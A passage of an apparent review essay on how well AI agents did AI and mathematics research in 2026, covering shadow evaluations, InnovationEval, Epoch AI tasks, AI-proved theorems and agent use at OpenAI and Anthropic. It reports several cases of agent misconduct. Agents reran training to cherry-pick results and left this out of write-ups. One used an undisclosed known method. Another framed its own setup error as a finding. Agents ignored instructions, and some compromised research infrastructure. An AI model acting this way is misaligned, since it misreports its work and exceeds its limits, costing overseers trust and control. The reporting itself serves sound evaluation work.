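| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods and good results, while the agent studies had not been selected this way. This difference must explain some of the gap. But most of the agентs' studies also diagnosed a problem in an artificial test that the agents had built themselves, and then stopped without proposing a solution.

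Sharing results may even have narrowed the search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an approach that scored well early instead of exploring others, much as Gao and Xiao's agents had copied the top reports. Wen and colleagues had reduced this problem by giving each agent a different starting direction, but people chose those directions.

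## Tests on research questions with no automatic score, 2026

In most tests of research agents, either a program scores the result, as in the nanoGPT speedrun, or reviewers score a paper, as with the AI Scientist's workshop submission. Neither method can settle whether an agent can do research.

A program can only score an answer that someone has already reduced to a number, so it can't score answers to questions such as "why does this model behave differently after training?" Epoch AI warns forecasters about "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Researchers at an AI company may have to coordinate five projects at once with no clear sign of success, and the usual benchmarks don't test this.

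Peer review can deal with open-ended questions, but it is noisy. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, one committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other rejected. Kirgis and colleagues add that selective reporting is a worse problem for machine-written papers, which cost so little that a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If decisions were independent, a developer who submitted ten papers, each with a 17% chance of acceptance, would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted.

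### Unpublished papers as a test

Kirgis and colleagues propose a third method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is finished but not public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's paper as if for a conference. The agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from its training data, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The first two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

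A language model's personas are stable patterns in how it behaves, and they can affect its safety after further training. The "personas" question was whether researchers can break a persona into separate traits, and measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits combine independently, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

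The other question was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this loss of accuracy without the correct answers for the new data. Standard statistical tests detect changes in the data, but they also flag harmless ones, such as a column in different units. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes and exploit something particular to this kind of model.

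Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each agent had its own computer, access to the open web, rented graphics processors and $3,000 for model calls. It could start other instances, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside automated reviewers. After the five days allowed, both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewers had marked "weak reject", so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite.

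| The authors' grades | Personas | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The personas agent trained copies of a model to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and treated each resulting change in the weights as a direction. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that this could be circular, because a model trained on formal text will use more formal words. Africa also saw little point in the method after the agent compared it with an existing one that adjusts a model's internal activity and found it no better. Africa was interested in one result, in which a model trained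 on the style of harmful answers picked up that style but did not misbehave more broadly.

The other agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's paper instead offered an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen recognised the alarm as a copy of published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

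### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable result needs | The TabPFN agent tested its ideas on artificially altered data and turned to real changes only in its last experiments |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | The same agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak reject |
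| Not backing out of dead ends | It ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never looked for a new one, with over 100 hours left |
| Poor sense of time and money | The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after 5, and spent just over a third of its money |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS |

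Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early attempts, but the agents tested these ideas on small datasets and dropped them too quickly. Suppose an agent has three ideas that would all work, but each quick test has only a 30% chance of showing that the idea works. The agent will then discard all three about a third of the time, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, each hasty rejection left them with a weaker one.

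The agents would probably have failed even with better criticism. The reviewing instances raised many of the same objections as the authors, but in long lists that mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts and had barely separated good papers from bad ones in ResearchArena's test.

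Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the stricter reviews because, if models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use the judgments to train them. But both papers deserved rejection, so this test cannot distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts, which is another reason for caution.

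Some of the researchers think the underlying cause was a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed. For example, an agent with no working alarm could still meet the requirement by writing about why alarms don't work.

### The scaffold and the graders

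A poor scaffold can hide what a model can do, as CORE-Bench showed. Kirgis and colleagues therefore reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, adding an outer loop to keep the agent from stopping early. Whenever the agent finished with time and money left, another instance reviewed the draft and the loop sent the agent back to work.

This agent, by contrast, spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for a full-scale test of the one it chose and only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was an improvement on the first run. But Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were still too small and that it contributed nothing new.

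Two other details suggest that the scaffold was not the main problem. The OpenClaw bug wiped the working text 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personas run, yet both agents failed in much the same way. The agents were also under a rule to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing instance judged that they had done enough. Both agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them.

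The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is the kind of mistake it was supposed to fix. AIDE² had succeeded at rewriting a scaffold, but it had grades on many tasks to show which rewrites helped. Improving a scaffold for open-ended research is much harder when each trial takes six days and an expert has to mark it.

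The graders are a more serious weakness. Africa and Nguyen knew that a machine had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of the human paper, which included an automatic search for traits, though the agent's instructions had not mentioned such a search. Africa noted that the comment should be left out of a real review, but it shows how easily graders can judge a paper against their own approach.

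Still, the automated reviewers saw only the papers and made many of the same criticisms, so prejudice alone doesn't seem to explain the rejections. It is less certain whether a blind reviewer would have given a 2 or a 3.

The experiment also covered only two papers, and no person attempted either question in six days for comparison. The original papers took months of work and far more computing, so the experiment cannot show that a human researcher would have done better under the same limits. It does show that the agents' main problem was not a shortage of resources, since they left much of their budgets unspent and the graders objected mostly to their choice of experiments.

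Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Two of them acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position on runaway self-improvement, and say they would like researchers who disagree to join the core team.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a score instead of a human grader. The agent must invent a language-model training method that performs as well as one from a recent paper it has not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

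With SDPO, a model learns from its own mistakes. Suppose it writes a program that crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt a low score, which doesn't show where the mistake was. SDPO gives the same model the error message and recalculates how likely each token of the attempt would be. Training then moves

$$p(x_t \mid \text{task}, x_{<t}) \quad\text{towards}\quad p(x_t \mid \text{task}, \text{error message}, x_{<t}),$$

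so that the model writes more as it would have if it had known about the error in advance. The model acts as its own teacher, and the correction applies to individual tokens.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to start from and no internet access. Each agent's result is the share of SDPO's gain that it achieved.

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical runs. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and the useful part appeared to copy earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This might have lowered its result, although the same model came first in Prime Intellect's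 speedrun.

Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result to take advantage of chance variation. Their working text shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote there that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

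In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol reported a negative result honestly. Sol took part in both tests, so the difference cannot be entirely due to the model. A likely explanation is that Sol had a score to raise in InnovationEval, but one run of each kind is weak evidence.

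Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up did not mention the method. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and none of these attempts did as well as the original.

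These later runs are a useful test of execution. A model that knows a method still has to get it working in unfamiliar code and determine whether a bad result comes from the idea or a bug. But SDPO is only one method, and an agent might find other methods easier to discover or build.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the agents' work against the standards for an employee's work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

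Every task would have needed revision or a fresh start, so the 65% figure does not mean that 65% of the work is ready to hand over. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

In a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* had made the same kind of mistake with errors from an overloaded service.

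In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported Epoch AI's results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard. That standard is high, and the tasks come from a single organisation and include some that aren't research. Models have still improved, and Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Its staff now partly automate that step.

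### Engineering and experimental judgment

Engineering was the agents' greatest strength in the shadow evaluation. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. The agents also caught some scientific mistakes. In five cases a worker instance invented or misreported a result, and the main agent noticed each time. InnovationEval shows the limits of the models' engineering skill, since even a model given the paper could not reproduce the full gain.

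The evidence on judgment is more mixed. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments when they don't have to write the code. The model proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. There were eight unpublished tasks in AI research, and at least two human experts attempted each. The measure is

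$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the best expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing the model needed to reach it}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. Each run cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1, the level at which the model would match the best expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Improvement in their final scores has not sped up in the same way, which suggests that newer models mainly reach good results with fewer experiments or ones that need less computing.

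This seems to contradict the shadow evaluation, where poor experiments were one of the main complaints. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, which may explain the difference. But TasteVal also requires less judgment. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal supplies the problem. Its score also shows how far the model has got. The personas agent had to decide for itself which traits mattered, how to measure them and when the answer was good enough. A shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 could help show which explanation is right.

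How much the remaining weakness matters depends on how much of AI research needs that kind of judgment. If agents speed up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and leave the rest unchanged, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If half the work becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job is only about twice as fast. AI as Normal Technology uses this argument, known as Amdahl's law, to explain why progress on scored tasks might not lead to explosive progress overall. However, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If most of it is improving things that a program can measure, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing a paper that the researchers who wrote these two papers would accept.

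## Mathematics and cryptography, 2026

While agents were failing to write acceptable papers about personas and TabPFN, other models settled famous open problems in mathematics. The first results of 2026 were much smaller, and much of the work was deciding which answers had any value.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public database tracks. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, tried 700 that the database listed as open. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length before answering. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia drafts a proof, checks it, corrects it and repeats these steps until it reaches a reliable conclusion. It also searches the web to confirm that the theorems it relies on exist, and uses other programs for complicated calculations.

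The checker is a language model too, so people still had to grade the answers. Google DeepMind's graders judged 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 correct. Only 13 of the correct ones answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 were valid proofs of a trivial reading of the problem.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that eight of the 13 were already in the literature and five seemed new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts four. Some problems were considered open only because nobody had noticed the existing answer. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for an Erdős problem that turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a success rate, because some of the problems were not open and people graded only a filtered set of answers.

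For a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own current research, so that models could not rely on already published answers. Most assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six lemmas, and experts judged that an internal OpenAI model had proved about five correctly.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. A team including researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam designed it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps needed to break it from about $2^{128}$ to about $2^{64}$. One researcher found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview in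 60 hours of model work, at a cost of about $100,000.

The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) that earlier attacks had not exploited. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic released code that recovers a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, in an expected 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone with such a server can run the code to check the result. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

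Anthropic also made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, 200 to 800 times faster. It published the researchers' prompts, and those that Willison (2026) quotes contain no mathematics. In these exchanges, the researcher's main contribution was to choose an ambitious goal and keep the model working on it. The researcher complained that models "think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", suggested AES with seven rounds as a target, and refused to let the model switch to something easier.

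### Hundreds of results at once

In August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an earlier model, according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a machine-checkable proof of each result.

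In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Liu groups them into 372 families of results and reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that most needed only a single prompt. A single prompt can start a long loop with many instances of the model, so this doesn't show that the model worked without a scaffold. In September, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents for a result about fluid flow.

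About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they were released. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and collaborators later ran their checking agent, OSVerify, on 11 of the preprints and found mistakes in every one, though mistakes in proofs can often be repaired.

The release also included a faster way to multiply large matrices. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and mathematicians have tried since the 1960s to find the smallest possible $\omega$. The schoolbook method gives 3. Decades of work had brought that down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's method gives 9/4, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by $2^{9/4} \approx 4.8$ instead of 8. By 27 October, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had published an explanation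 and an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

In a 111-page preprint released on 24 November, OpenAI argues that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4, and gives a machine-checked proof of part of the argument (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). This claim goes well beyond AlphaEvolve's result, which saved one multiplication for 4×4 matrices. An evaluator can test a proposed algorithm by running it, but a claim about every possible algorithm needs a proof.

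### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below $x$ is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$.

In August, a member of Anthropic's staff challenged an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. In October, OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the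 full hypothesis, made with Claude.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long parts of Alpöge's announcement, which covers who had which idea but not the program around the model. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied much of the rest.

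One of Claude's ideas was to adapt an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis by counting how many times a function is zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this count, so Claude proposed replacing it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one family to another. A sum over the first $X$ numbers would need a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand links for the first million numbers. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

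### What Lean checks

A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean. Lean is a language for formal proofs, in which every step follows from the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Authors usually build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

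Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it |
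| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Could a bug in Lean let a false proof through? | Several independent checkers accepted the proof |

Bugs in proof checkers were a more serious concern in 2026 because AI models were good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes building one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. The checker has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of set theory. Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

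No checker can answer the first question, because the kernel has no access to what people meant. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the condition on $n$ were "at least 3 and less than 3", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a worthless theorem. Fifty of Aletheia's answers had a similar fault in ordinary English.

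The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. Other statements are much harder to check. When Buzzard wrote, stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of a machine-checked theorem classifying the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family.

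In about 38 of the 290 October results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. The paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, claims to prove it in full generality, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

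OpenAI's September proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, but people disagree about what it settled. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported it as the solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but Liu says the prize problem is the version without the force.

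### Why mathematics and not machine learning?

One explanation is that mathematicians ask definite questions. First Proof and the shadow evaluation both used unpublished research that the models could not have remembered, but First Proof gave the models ten precise statements to prove, and Aletheia proved six. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as an answer, and both of their papers failed. The comparison is imperfect because proving a lemma is only part of writing a paper, but another part is breaking the project into provable lemmas, and First Proof had already done that for the models.

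But a definite question isn't enough. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol was told exactly what to improve and how to measure it, yet it achieved only 15% of the gain from a human-invented method. Machine-learning agents must also wait for experiments and cope with noisy results, which most mathematical reasoning doesn't involve.

The second explanation is that failures are easy to discard when answers can be checked. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish only the successes. If each of the 372 families solved one problem, the success rate was about 9%. An agent with that success rate on open-ended questions would fail two attempts out of two $0.91^2 \approx 83\%$ of the time. The shadow evaluation's two rejections are therefore consistent with agents being no worse at machine learning than OpenAI's model was at mathematics. Nobody can yet run 4,000 such attempts and pick out the good papers,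 because an expert has to judge each one.

The models themselves may also have been stronger. OpenAI's October model was internal and Anthropic's August model was an unreleased research version, while the shadow evaluation used models that anyone could buy. This probably explains part of the difference, but released models have also solved research problems in mathematics with the right scaffold. Rethlas, which *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes, has one agent write a proof and another check it and send back criticisms. A separate agent, Archon, can then translate the proof into Lean. Danus adds a team that shares a network of verified facts, and Pharos adapts Danus to stronger models. Liu, who helped to build these systems, compares them with the models alone:

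| Problem | Model alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A question about matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
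| A new proof of a known theorem, Hartshorne's conjecture | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

Liu chose these cases as representative, and they don't give a success rate. But GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on the TabPFN question, at a cost of $3,000, and contributed nothing new. Its success with matroids suggests that results depend a good deal on the type of question.

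### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The mathematician William Thurston expressed a similar idea in 1994, when he wrote that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

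Famous problems were a good proxy because solving them normally required new ideas that others could then learn and use elsewhere. This does not hold for the Riemann proof, which lets mathematicians be certain that the theorem is true without knowing why. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Alpöge is more optimistic and expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps immediately.

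Other AI proofs have been easier to learn from. Nine mathematicians verified and explained OpenAI's May disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. Experts had worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). People did this work after the announcements, and for only a few of the most famous results. OpenAI's October release alone contained hundreds more.

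The Riemann proof shows why the work is worth doing. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method, and the final proof developed from that method. Alpöge had to understand the simpler case well enough to see where else its ideas might apply, and a certificate that the theorem was true could not have provided that understanding.

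## Measured use inside AI companies, 2026

Most of the tests so far gave an agent a preselected question. AI companies also use agents every day in their researchers' ordinary work, and in 2026 they began to publish figures on this use. The figures cover far more work than any test, but the tasks were not fixed in advance, so it is harder to tell what a change in the figures means.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

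In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company has met this goal. By "research intern" OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

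Much of what the agents failed at in the shadow evaluation was not "well-defined". People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

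OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's task list. In January, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output, but this may understate the agents' role in planning, because deciding what to work on takes few words.

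By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts all the time agents run, whether or not their work is useful.

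### How OpenAI counted successes

A better measure is how often the agents finish what researchers ask for. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review records of agent sessions and group the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, such as two to four hours. The classifier also looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded and whether a person had to step in. The September analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

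Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method and looked at tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

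| Task | Period | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

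The gap between the last two rows is larger than the total improvement since March. Watching a run is a narrow job with a fairly clear question, whether something has gone wrong. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, which is probably why agents need more help with it.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and this is the most serious weakness in the comparison. Suppose that researchers delegate only those last two jobs and that the agents never improve. If a tenth of the tasks are watching runs, the overall success rate is

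$$0.1 \times 0.79 + 0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 30\%.$$

If researchers later delegate equal numbers of each kind of task, the rate rises to 52%. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour task of one kind can be much harder for an agent than a three-hour task of another. The September report found more monitoring among the delegated work, but also more long and high-level tasks, which could lower the success rate and hide some real improvement. The rise from 23% to 46% is so large that better agents probably explain a good part of it, but the data don't show how much.

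Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort a success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the classifier can judge only 70, of which 32 succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Research tasks often end without a clear outcome, and a person's judgment matters most for those tasks.

Usage rose even faster than success. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. By October the figure was $2,400, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Emberson estimated the growth rate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by fitting trend lines to the usage data.

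These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices, not what the work cost OpenAI. They rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model or a scaffold makes more calls for the same job. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI did its own measuring, while METR, an outside organization, did some of the measuring at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use and staff surveys. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those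 models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

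| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier models' capabilities, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to public benchmarks than other companies do, in which case a wider comparison would understate its progress.

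METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls that figure substantially uncertain, and readers can't derive it from the public data. If it means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic without AI's help would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

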